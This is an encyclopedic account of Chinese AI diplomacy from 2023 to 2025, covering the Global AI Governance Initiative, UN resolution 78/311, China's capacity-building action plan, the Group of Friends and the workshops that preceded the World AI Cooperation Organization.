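# Chinese AI diplomacy before the World AI Cooperation Organization, 2023 to 2025

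## The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). For nearly two years before the proposal, China set out its views on AI governance (the rules, standards and institutions that guide how AI is built and used) in its own statements, at the United Nations and at an annual conference in Shanghai. The first of these statements was the Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative), which President Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023. It is less than two pages long and is not binding, but its last sentence expresses support for talks on an international institution for AI.

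### The setting in autumn 2023

Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. On 17 October 2023, the day before Xi spoke, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gave China's military modernisation as the reason. In Beijing the controls looked like containment, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, trace much of China's AI diplomacy to fear of containment. They add that Chinese confidence had slipped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that Chinese scholars who had rated their country level with the United States began to describe it as a "world leading follower".

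Western governments were also building AI policy forums without China. The G7 had opened its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and the Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020, tied its work to its members' democratic values. Britain, however, invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On 26 October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the members of his new advisory body on AI, including Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Huang's column *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, from the weeks around the Bletchley summit, notes that Xi had proposed an AI study group within BRICS (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) in August.

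The Chinese texts of these years use several common diplomatic terms. "Global South" refers to developing countries as a group. The "AI divide" is the gap, between and within countries, in access to AI and the ability to develop it. "Capacity-building" means helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions to use and govern a technology. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) locates the divide in education, research capacity and infrastructure. The divide begins with basic connectivity, and a third of humanity was still offline when Guterres (2026) gave the address *Technology that will shape the future of humanity must be shaped by all humanity* at a conference in Shanghai. A country without data centres or AI researchers also has few experts to send to the meetings where others write the rules. A complaint about access therefore easily leads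 to one about representation, and China made both complaints.

### From the Belt and Road Forum to the UN

Xi announced the initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, largely from the Global South. His keynote, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (2023), listed eight steps that China would take, and AI came under the fifth, on science and technology. The AI item had no figure attached, unlike neighbouring promises such as bringing the number of joint laboratories with China's partners to 100 within five years, as summarised by China's Ministry of Commerce. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, released the initiative's text, as Digital Watch reported in *China launches global AI governance initiative*.

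Five days after the speech, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, sent the Initiative to Guterres and asked him to circulate it. The UN issued it as document A/78/565, dated 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Zhang's covering note, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, listed five General Assembly agenda items to file it under. None of the items mentions AI; two concern technology and development, one information security, one criminal uses of communications technology, and one the convention against biological weapons. Any member state can ask for a document to be circulated. Other states do not vote on the request, and circulation gives the contents no legal standing. But it put China's proposals in front of every UN mission as an official document that later drafts could refer to.

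### The eleven proposals

The English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2023, has three introductory paragraphs followed by eleven unnumbered proposals. Ten of the proposals begin with "We should" and one with "We must".

Under the proposal on sovereignty, suppliers of AI products or services to another country should respect its sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, points out that the Chinese version, unlike the English, also calls on suppliers to accept the other country's legal jurisdiction. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". These provisions give a small state that buys foreign AI a claim that its own courts and regulators come first, and the Chinese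 government the same claim against any foreign company whose chatbot might show Chinese users information that the censors forbid. Huang connects the passage with the worries about losing control that Chinese policymakers voiced after ChatGPT appeared, and notes that "national sovereignty" had become a separate principle, whereas a few months earlier Zhang had spoken only of fitting rules to each country's conditions. The Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI’s Future* traces the idea to "cyber sovereignty", the Chinese doctrine that each state may govern the internet within its borders.

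The Initiative claims for all states the same right to build and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". "Social system" covers one-party states, and forums that tie membership to democratic values distinguish between countries on that basis. The Initiative also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the United States is the obvious target. The new American rules were only a day old when Xi spoke, so the passage can hardly be a reply to them in particular. Huang finds the same grievance in a Chinese position paper of November 2022 and in Zhang's speech to the Security Council in July 2023, which criticized "exclusive small clubs". "Unilateral coercive measures" is also a standard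 UN term for sanctions that a state imposes without the Security Council, and developing countries regularly vote in the General Assembly to condemn them, so China was expressing its complaint about chips in language that many other governments already used.

The initiative devotes half a sentence to open-source sharing. It calls on countries to share AI knowledge and make AI technologies public "under open-source terms", which means others may freely use and adapt the code or trained model. China did not promise to release any of its own technologies. The editor of ChinaTalk, the newsletter that carried Huang's column, found the line "particularly awkward" because the Cyberspace Administration had recently banned Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing open models. China later went further in practice than the initiative's brief wording, and by July 2026 Guterres was calling the country's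 open-source strategy "an enormous global success".

The proposals on risk would have been the most familiar to readers in London or Washington. China wants "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with management that varies by tier and category. It wants developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also asks for joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised crime, and for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, especially from major countries. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) counts the testing proposal among signs of Chinese interest in cooperating on AI risk. Huang thought that shared security concerns gave democracies something concrete to discuss with Beijing.

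The Initiative does not specify whether each country or an international body would test AI systems, what would put a system in a high-risk tier, or what would happen if one failed. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The English version uses only "security", although earlier Chinese statements had also used "safety". Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out that in Chinese policy *anquan* extends to national security. "Secure" AI could therefore mean AI that does not harm its users or AI that does not destabilize the state.

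Last, the Initiative calls for developing countries to have more "representation and voice" and for all countries to enjoy "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules". It asks richer countries to cooperate with developing countries and help them close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it, but sets no budget, programme or date for this. Its proposal on decision-making calls for consensus, with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Any participant can block a rule that needs consensus, which protects both weak states and China.

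### An institution "within the United Nations framework"

In the Initiative's final sentence, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on setting up "an international institution to govern AI", and on joint work on the major international questions of AI development, security and governance. The proposed institution was important enough that the Foreign Ministry kept it when it condensed the eleven proposals into five points on the day of the speech. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which contains the five points, omits open source, human control and the phrase about unilateral coercive measures.

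Read literally, the sentence commits China only to supporting talks, not to founding, hosting, funding or obeying a body. China could not easily have opposed such talks at the UN afterwards. The sentence contains nothing on members, votes or powers, and "govern" could mean very different things. Brookings, a Washington research institute, lists Guterres and three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, among those who at the time wanted a strong regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. Inspectors for AI would need access to Chinese laboratories and data centres, which is hard to reconcile with the passage on sovereignty a page earlier. A forum for exchanging views would satisfy the wording as well as such a regulator would.

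The phrase "within the United Nations framework" applies only to the discussions, so the institution that came out of them might be a UN agency or a separate organisation with its own treaty and members. Huang says China chose the UN as the venue because developing countries "call the shots" there, which they do not in the G7 or the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies.

WAICO only partly matches the sentence, since it is an independent organisation and China proposed it at a conference in Shanghai. Guterres told the 2026 edition of that conference that WAICO was the Initiative's "natural development". He was a guest complimenting his hosts, but the wording of the founding agreement gives his claim some support. According to the Foreign Ministry, the agreement repeats the Initiative's people-centred principle and its formula of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared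 benefits". That formula is also a Belt and Road motto, and Chinese diplomats use it for many purposes. Its presence in both texts is good evidence that they share an author, but only weak evidence that China was already planning WAICO in 2023.

### Official and critical readings

The Foreign Ministry presented the Initiative as a constructive answer to concerns shared by all countries, and as a blueprint for making rules. Chen (2026), a vice president of Fudan University in Shanghai, makes the sympathetic case at more length in *AI for good, co-creating the future*. Chen argues that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, that many in the Global South cannot yet exercise it, and that China has therefore put capacity-building at the centre of its diplomacy. Khodachek and Leksyutina (2026), in *Conflicting views*, a column in the state-owned China Daily, also stress China's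 work through the UN and its attention to the Global South.

The Initiative's wording supports the claim about representation. A government with no seat in the G7 or the Global Partnership on AI would gain from equal rules and a UN venue even without funding. Chen also claims that the Initiative offers "practical and workable guidance", but this is harder to accept because the Initiative contains no procedure that anyone could follow.

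Critics think the initiative serves China's own interests. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the lines on exclusive groups and coercive measures a "thinly veiled broadside" at Washington, meant to undermine the legitimacy of its chip controls while casting China as a partner in development. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, expected the emphasis on developing countries to bring China business as well as leadership. The critics are plainly right about the text on export controls. The passage on supply chains also does much more for China than for most developing countries, which lack money, electricity and trained people far more than American export licences.

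Some of the Initiative's wording fits the charge that China is defending state control. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that Beijing treats AI governance as a way to entrench the state's power and wants to spread its authoritarian norms abroad. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, a 2026 Australian commentary in The Strategist, also describes China as exporting "illiberal values". The phrase "human rights" does not appear in the Initiative, although according to Huang, China had discussed human rights in its 2022 position paper. On privacy, China opposes the theft and "other illegal collection and use" of personal information, which does not cover surveillance that a state's own laws allow.

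Other passages of the Initiative fit these criticisms less well. China rejects discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, and invites companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals to take part in governance. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2025)* is therefore wrong that the Initiative allows only countries to cooperate on AI. The Jamestown Foundation's milder complaint, that China's framework pays limited attention to non-governmental actors, is more accurate, because the text welcomes them but gives them no defined role. Basu's evidence that China exports authoritarian norms comes mostly from Chinese conduct, such as the sale of infrastructure and the likelihood that Chinese models will censor answers abroad. Nothing in the Initiative calls on other states to copy Chinese censorship. It claims that every state,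 including China, has the right to make its own rules without outside interference. This is a defence of state control at home, and a government with quite different politics could accept it. The Lowy commentary also accuses the Chinese government of breaking its own principle by using AI to produce disinformation, including during Taiwan's election of January 2024.

Qiao-Franco and van Beek's reading fits the text best because it treats the two motives as compatible. The offer can serve China's interests and still have some value to the governments that receive it. In their account, the Initiative imposes no specific commitments, helps China claim the moral high ground against the countries it blames for holding back its technology, and appeals to governments that seldom have much influence on international norms.

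China continued to take part in Western-led talks after launching the Initiative. Two weeks after Xi's speech, it backed the Bletchley Declaration as one of 28 participants, by the count in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Support for the Initiative is harder to measure because China issued it alone and did not open it for others to sign. Audrye Wong, writing in War on the Rocks in 2026, sees China gaining diplomatic ground in developing countries with such proposals, but Basu found in May 2026 that those countries had not explicitly endorsed its push. In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework to give the Initiative some technical substance and, unusually, issued an English version. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that the Initiative also guided the resolution on AI capacity-building that China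 brought to the UN General Assembly in 2024, which other governments could co-sponsor.

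## The UN resolution on AI capacity-building of July 2024

Unlike the Initiative, a General Assembly resolution is open to all 193 UN members, who can negotiate its wording, add their names to it or demand a vote. In March 2024 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced that China would propose a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July as resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024).

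### An American text and a Chinese one

When Wang made his announcement, American diplomats were finishing a resolution of their own, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The United States took comments from 120 countries, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and developing countries had language added on threats to jobs and the need for electricity and broadband. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been seeking China's support since December. On 14 March dozens of states, including India, Japan and Kenya, backed the draft in the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). China was not among them but joined "at the last minute", according to Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). On 21 March the Assembly adopted the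 text as resolution 78/265, with 123 co-sponsors.

China then held four rounds of consultations on its own draft, which it introduced on behalf of a core group of 19 countries, including itself. The version that the UN General Assembly circulated on 25 June lists 28 sponsors, none of them Western. They include Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, as well as Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, four countries then under American sanctions. Liberia, another sponsor, had also put its name to the American statement in March. By the time the resolution was adopted, it had 143 co-sponsors, including the United States. A UN Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, sometimes wrongly said to have tabled the draft, was formed only in December.

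A co-sponsor is a state that puts its name to a draft before adoption. Co-sponsoring shows approval but creates no legal duty and requires no spending. When a resolution is adopted without a vote, the Assembly's president asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares the text adopted. The record therefore does not show which governments wanted the resolution and which merely had no reason to stop it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding on either group.

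To win consensus, however, a sponsor has to compromise on wording. Any member could have asked for a vote on the Chinese draft. China would almost certainly have won, but Western abstentions would have made the resolution look like the position of one camp. That risk gave the United States and its allies influence over the text, even though developing countries far outnumber them. The draft of 25 June reads the same as the adopted resolution, so the negotiations had ended before the UN published the draft.

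### The operative paragraphs

The preamble limits the resolution to AI "in the non-military domain". The UN General Assembly then undertakes, in the first of fifteen numbered paragraphs, to close the AI divide and other digital gaps and to increase cooperation on capacity-building in developing countries. That cooperation can be North-South, South-South or "triangular", the UN's word for projects between developing countries with support from a richer country or an international organisation.

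Paragraph 5 lists the means: policy exchanges, technical assistance, training, joint research laboratories, AI capacity-building centres, seminars and technology transfer. It addresses "developed countries and those developing countries in a position to do so", which covers China without contradicting its claim to be a developing country. The Assembly only "encourages" these activities, which is weaker than "calls upon", and names no sums. Paragraphs 2 and 9 are just as weak on funding. Paragraph 2 encourages more financing, "including by drawing on voluntary cooperative initiatives", and paragraph 9 asks UN agencies to help within their existing mandates and resources.

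In paragraph 6 the Assembly calls for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" throughout the life cycle of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems, from design to decommissioning. It does not define discrimination or name anyone to judge complaints about it.

In paragraph 12, the Assembly supports the UN in "a central and coordinating role in international development cooperation". Development cooperation means aid, training and technical help, which the UN had coordinated for decades. The paragraph does not mention AI. The closest the resolution comes to giving the UN a special place in AI is a line in the preamble on its "important role to play in artificial intelligence capacity-building". Chinese officials described the UN's role more broadly. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 2, 2024*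 (2024), Mao told reporters that the resolution "supports the United Nations in playing a central role", leaving out the words that limit the role to development. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* that Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang Jun as China's ambassador to the UN, said China had wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The other members did not agree to that role in paragraph 12.

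The South Centre (2024), a Geneva think tank run by developing countries, reads the resolution as a call for "international frameworks and agreements" on AI governance, with common standards for ethical AI, but no paragraph contains such a call. In paragraph 13, the General Assembly asks the UN system to do more on capacity-building, including through "voluntary and transparent cooperation frameworks or initiatives", and to help developing countries take part in AI processes. China and others could cite this when they set up voluntary schemes at the UN. It did not authorise a new organisation or a set of rules, and in paragraph 10 the Assembly asks organisations outside the UN system to make full use of "existing international and regional mechanisms and platforms".

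The resolution's most important omission for the history of WAICO is the idea of an international institution to govern AI. China had called for UN talks on such an institution less than nine months before it brought the resolution to the UN. It may have dropped the idea during the consultations or may never have put it in the draft. Either way, the July resolution gave WAICO a subject, capacity-building, but no mandate.

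Paragraph 15 contains the only task with a deadline. The Assembly asked Guterres to report on the "unique challenges" that developing countries face in AI capacity-building, and to make recommendations, at its eightieth session, which would open in September 2025. He was to do this "within existing resources, processes and documents", so the request came with no extra budget.

### The Initiative and the resolution side by side

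The two texts differ partly because the resolution covers a narrower subject, and partly because it had to be acceptable to the whole Assembly, while the other text states only China's own position.

| Subject | Initiative, October 2023 | Resolution 78/311, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and export controls | Opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | Concern about "actions inconsistent with international law"; call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
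| Equality between states | "Equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" | "Equal opportunities", with respect for intellectual property |
| Open source | Countries should make AI technologies public "under open-source terms" | States should consider "the benefits and risks" |
| Sovereignty | Foreign suppliers must respect it and "strictly abide by" local laws | No mention; help should fit "national needs, policies and priorities" |
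| Human rights | No mention | States must respect them |
| Military AI | Asks for a "prudent and responsible attitude" | Outside the resolution's scope |
| New institution | Supports UN talks on one | No mention |

The attack on coercive measures changed the most, since a government that uses sanctions and export controls could hardly have endorsed the Initiative's phrase. The new wording, "actions inconsistent with international law", names no specific measures. China can say that it covers the American chip controls, the United States can say that its controls are lawful, and both can endorse the sentence. The line on the business environment is just as open to interpretation, since China can cite it against the United States and foreign companies can cite it when they complain about access to the Chinese market.

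The resolution protects technology owners more than the Initiative did. Transfers are to take place "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner must agree to the price and conditions, and a poor country cannot use the resolution to demand the technology. The reference to intellectual property has the same effect. The Initiative had simply recommended open-source AI, but the Assembly treats it as one possibility "among other methods and business models" and notes its potential risks as well as its benefits.

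The resolution refers to human rights repeatedly. The Assembly recalls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the opening line, describes trustworthy AI as being "in full respect, promotion and protection of human rights", and states in paragraph 3 that human rights and fundamental freedoms "must be respected".

Much of this new language came from the American resolution of March, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024). The operative part of that text begins with the same promise to bridge AI and other digital divides "between and within countries". It contains the same list of eleven stages in an AI system's life cycle, the same description of trustworthy AI in terms of human rights, the same condition on technology transfer and the same concern for multilingual training data. Even the clause on developing countries' "effective, equitable and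 meaningful participation and representation" in governance forums, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry stressed the day after the July resolution was adopted, is in the March text almost word for word.

UN delegations routinely borrow "agreed language" in this way, because a government that has accepted a phrase finds it awkward to reject it three months later. China had co-sponsored the March resolution, so it had accepted these phrases before its own consultations were over. The changes therefore suggest that the March resolution had set the vocabulary for any later UN text on AI, and that China chose to work within it. They are only weak evidence that American negotiators forced concessions on China in May or June.

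The borrowing was also selective. In the March text the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. It devoted seventeen sub-paragraphs to national measures, many of them safeguards such as testing before release, incident reporting, watermarks on AI-generated content and human review of automated decisions. Hardly any of these safeguards reappear in July. The July text never uses the word "privacy", and it omits "privacy preserving" from the sentence it copies on the qualities of trustworthy AI. In March the Assembly said that misuse of AI would "pose risks" and named several, including discrimination and interference with privacy, but in July it said that misuse "could pose potential risks and challenges" and gave no examples.

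### Three readings of the resolution

Fu Cong called the two resolutions complementary, the American one "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity-building, and thanked the United States for its "positive role". At the same press appearance, ABC News reported, he used the Chinese resolution to criticise a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. He called the restrictions "sanctions", said they would divide the world over AI standards and rules, and argued that such measures did not foster the inclusive business environment called for in paragraph 6 of the resolution.

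This was a clever use of the text, but the argument has little force. The United States co-sponsored the resolution ten days after proposing the investment rule, and evidently saw no conflict between the two. Paragraph 6 neither prohibits nor permits restrictions on national security grounds. China did gain a sentence with American backing that it could quote whenever Washington tightened its controls.

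Nate Evans, the spokesman for the American mission, said a day later that the negotiations had shaped the text to "further the vision and approach the US set out in March", according to LatestLY's *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, an updated copy of the same agency story. He said the United States had worked with other countries to strengthen the language on trustworthy AI that respects human rights, on digital inclusion and on sustainable development. The overlap in wording largely supports his account. Capacity-building was also never a purely Chinese theme, since Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, had listed it among the developing countries' priorities that the March resolution addressed. But Sullivan also described the protection of human rights as critical to that resolution, and the July text kept the development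 part of the American approach while omitting most of its safeguards, including the most demanding human rights provisions.

Bloomberg News called the resolution "largely symbolic" and saw it mainly as a move in a contest over who would write the rules for AI. The Associated Press saw the same rivalry, but also a first round of cooperation between China and the United States. Bloomberg's description is accurate as far as law and money go, since the resolution placed no new obligations on any government. But China wanted to lead on capacity-building, and the resolution helped it enough to justify accepting some weaker wording. China's case had previously rested on its own statements, and it could now cite a decision that the whole General Assembly had accepted. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said at once that China would follow up on the resolution and help other countries develop their capacities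 "under the UN framework".

### What followed at the UN

In its annotated list of agenda items, the UN General Assembly (2025) included the report that Guterres was to write under paragraph 15 among the documents expected for its eightieth session. It is unclear whether he has delivered it. Two of his reports from July 2025 cover related topics, but both respond to other requests.

One of them, the UN's *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2025), follows from a resolution of December 2023 and discusses AI only in passing. But it relays some ambitious ideas from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, including regional centres of excellence and shared international AI infrastructure modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

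The other report covers funding, which resolution 78/311 had left almost entirely to goodwill. It originated in the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. In paragraph 14 of the July resolution, the General Assembly had looked forward to the Compact and to the final report of Guterres's advisory body on AI, which was also published in September. The advisory body recommended a network of AI capacity-building centres, a global fund for AI and a global framework for data, according to published remarks by the UN deputy secretary-general. UN members included many of the body's recommendations in the Compact, in which they also asked Guterres for options for voluntary financing.

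In the resulting report, which the UN (2025) issued on 2 July 2025, Guterres sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have weak electricity and internet connections, hardly any specialists or usable data, and often no national AI strategy. Tier 4 countries develop leading models themselves. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no AI strategy. Guterres does not expect private investors to close the gap at the bottom, because the returns there are too low for the risk. He suggests that countries in the two lowest tiers start with a small amount of local computing power and rent the rest through the cloud, funded by aid, philanthropy or domestic revenue.

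The resolution's call for a non-discriminatory business environment matters to a country with companies that want to buy chips or attract investors, as China's do. For a tier 0 country, where the report finds private-sector engagement "extremely low to non-existent", the useful parts are those on training, infrastructure and finance, but nobody promised any money for them.

Guterres kept pressing for the fund, calling for $3 billion at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to eTrade for all's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*. In July 2026 he announced that he would soon present recommendations for it, and that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, as reported in Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). China was among those countries, and it founded WAICO as a separate organisation that same month.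 The fund and the network both came from the advisory body and the Compact, and resolution 78/311 can at most have helped them by showing how many governments wanted something of the kind.

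## China's capacity-building action plan and the Group of Friends

Resolution 78/311 encouraged any government able to offer AI training and technical help to do so, and China began within about two months. China and the UN Secretariat held a first Workshop on AI Capacity Building in Shanghai from 3 to 6 September 2024. Guterres attended the opening, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The Workshop on AI Capacity Building Seminar held in Shanghai* (2024). He said there that AI capacity lay with "a handful of powerful companies – and even fewer countries", as reported in UN Geneva's *Make AI work for everyone, UN chief says* (2024).

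On 25 September, China and Zambia hosted a meeting on AI capacity-building at UN headquarters, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Serbia's president, a senior Indonesian minister and representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended, according to *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). In his speech, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, Wang (2024) said that nearly 40 countries had taken part in the Shanghai workshop, and announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All (the Capacity-Building Action Plan).

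### Five goals and ten actions

The plan, reprinted in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*, sets five goals for all countries and lists ten actions for China. The table groups the actions under the goals, roughly as Wang did in his speech. "AI Plus" is a Chinese policy term for bringing AI into existing industries.

| Goal | China's own actions |
|---|---|
| Connect AI and digital infrastructure | Develop infrastructure and joint laboratories with other countries |
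| Apply AI across industries ("AI Plus") | Cooperate on AI models and their uses in health care, farming, education and manufacturing; use AI for climate and biodiversity; establish an international cooperation platform |
| Raise AI literacy and train people | Hold short and medium-term courses; hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025; spread AI literacy among the public |
| Improve data security and diversity | Develop language and data resources; improve data infrastructure |
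| Keep AI safe, reliable and controllable | Coordinate AI strategies and share practices in testing, certification and regulation |

The plan repeats the July resolution's wording in supporting a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation. It goes further than the resolution in calling for the protection of "personal privacy", a term absent from the July text, and for global risk assessment frameworks, standards and a governance system under the UN. In his speech, Wang also called for a UN-based AI governance mechanism in which all countries would take part. China had therefore not given up the idea of an international institution, although the resolution did not include it.

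In nine of the ten actions, China says it "is ready" to do something. Such a commitment is nearly impossible to break because it includes no partner, budget or date, and if nothing happens, China can say that nobody took up the offer. Two actions contain the word "will". In one, China promises short and medium-term courses but doesn't say how many. In the other, it promises ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. This is the only commitment an outsider can check, though the ten were to build "on the first Workshop", which could mean ten more or ten in all.

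The action most obviously relevant to WAICO is the offer to establish "an international cooperation platform for AI capacity-building". The plan does not describe the platform's members, location or legal form. Under the same action, China said that its AI companies and industry alliances were ready to exchange experience with other countries and build open-source communities. Wang also mentioned the platform under the heading on industry, so in 2024 it sounded more like a business forum than a treaty-based organisation.

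Chinese officials later connected the plan with WAICO. In July 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said China would use "the platform provided by WAICO" to keep carrying out the July resolution and the plan. It also wanted WAICO to be a platform "connecting supply with demand", which fits the commercial tone of the 2024 offer. *WAICO* (2026), from the Chinese state's science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, lists the plan among the steps that came before the organisation. But saying that WAICO will help carry out the plan is a weaker claim than saying it is the platform promised in 2024. Chinese officials also use the word "platform" freely. In *Developing AI for Good and for All*, China's deputy foreign minister, Ma (2025), used it for the Group of Friends two months before the WAICO proposal.

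### An informal group at the UN

Wang had proposed the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building in the same speech. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal group of countries interested in a particular issue. Countries can form one without a treaty or a General Assembly decision. It cannot bind its members, and its influence depends on what its organisers do with it.

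China already ran a larger Group of Friends for its Global Development Initiative, a development programme Xi announced in 2021. That group had more than 80 members by August 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' progress report on the programme, *全球发展倡议进展报告* (2025). It had made joint statements at UN meetings on food security and development finance, and had submitted an unofficial paper for the UN's Summit of the Future. The AI group has mainly held meetings and workshops.

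China and Zambia launched the AI group in New York on 3 December 2024. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* reports that more than 80 other countries attended, including the United States, Britain and France. Diplomats go to such meetings to hear what a rival is offering, and attending does not make their countries members or commit their governments to anything. In May 2025, Ma told officials from nearly 40 countries and regional organisations that "many" of their countries belonged to the group, implying that some did not. Chinese accounts of the group's meetings give attendance figures but no membership figure, so its size is unclear.

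In April 2025 the two co-chairs sent questionnaires asking UN members and international organisations what they expected of the group, according to *Opening Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2025). Fu gave the speech at a side event on 6 May, which drew over 100 people from more than 70 countries and organisations. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain and the deputy head of the UN's telecommunication agency also spoke, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation* (2025). A meeting on 5 May 2026 drew over 120 people, but from only about 50 countries and organisations, according to the association's *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI* (2026).

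Zambia's role lets China present the group as a joint project of developing countries, and it gives Zambia a prominent place in a UN debate that richer countries usually lead. Zambia's ambassador to the UN, Chola Milambo, has praised China warmly but has also used the position to make his own demands. At the May 2026 meeting, iAfrica reported, he called for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions so that developing countries could shape how AI is deployed rather than simply receive it. Two months later Zambia was one of the 29 founders of WAICO, according to Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity*.

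The Group of Friends of Global Governance is a separate Chinese-led body, formed in 2025. Semafor describes it as a counter to American and European influence, and reported on its meeting at a UN AI conference in Geneva in July 2026. Chinese officials and executives were there to recommend open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and other countries. The two groups are easy to confuse, partly because they share speakers. Wang Jian, who built Alibaba's cloud business, spoke in Geneva and at the AI group's meeting two months earlier.

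### Three workshops out of ten

The Chinese government has held three workshops in the numbered series that began in Shanghai. The second took place at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 12 to 17 May 2025, with 37 representatives from 35 developing countries, according to China Daily (2025). The third opened at East China Normal University in Shanghai on 20 October 2025. It had 38 participants from 21 countries, according to Yao (2026) in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from a Fudan University research centre. In May 2026, four months after the deadline for the ten workshops, Fu still put the number at three, as reported in China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026).

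China could raise the total by counting other courses, since the plan's wording, "workshops and seminars", is broad. *AI offers fresh potential for group's cooperation* (BRICS PartNIR Innovation Center, 2024) describes one candidate, a 20-day course on AI technology and governance that a BRICS innovation centre in Xiamen organised for 30 people from 16 countries in the autumn of 2024. There may be another, because Fu said in May 2025, six days before the second numbered workshop opened, that two seminars had already been held, in Shanghai and Beijing. Adding both would bring the total to five, half of what China had promised.

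The attendance figures are also hard to reconcile. Fu said the two seminars had over 180 participants, but a year later the total given for three workshops was "nearly 200" representatives of member states. The later figure may exclude some people counted in the earlier one, such as Chinese participants or UN staff. On either count, the programme is much smaller than China's Global Development Initiative, which has provided 60,000 training places, according to the Foreign Ministry's progress report.

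The participants were mostly government officials, and the workshops gave them an overview of AI rather than technical training. At Tsinghua they heard lectures on AI development and governance and visited AI companies. Xue Lan, who directs the university's institute for international AI governance, gave the opening lecture (Tsinghua University, *The Second Workshop on AI Capacity Building held*). The Shanghai programme in October covered ethics, governance, industry and education, with visits to robotics centres, universities and medical institutions. On the fourth day, Chinese companies presented their products at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The workshop was held to carry out a UN resolution, but *AI for all* (Bi, 2025) reports that the institute's director, Song Haitao, also invited the visitors to engage with WAICO, a planned organisation outside the UN.

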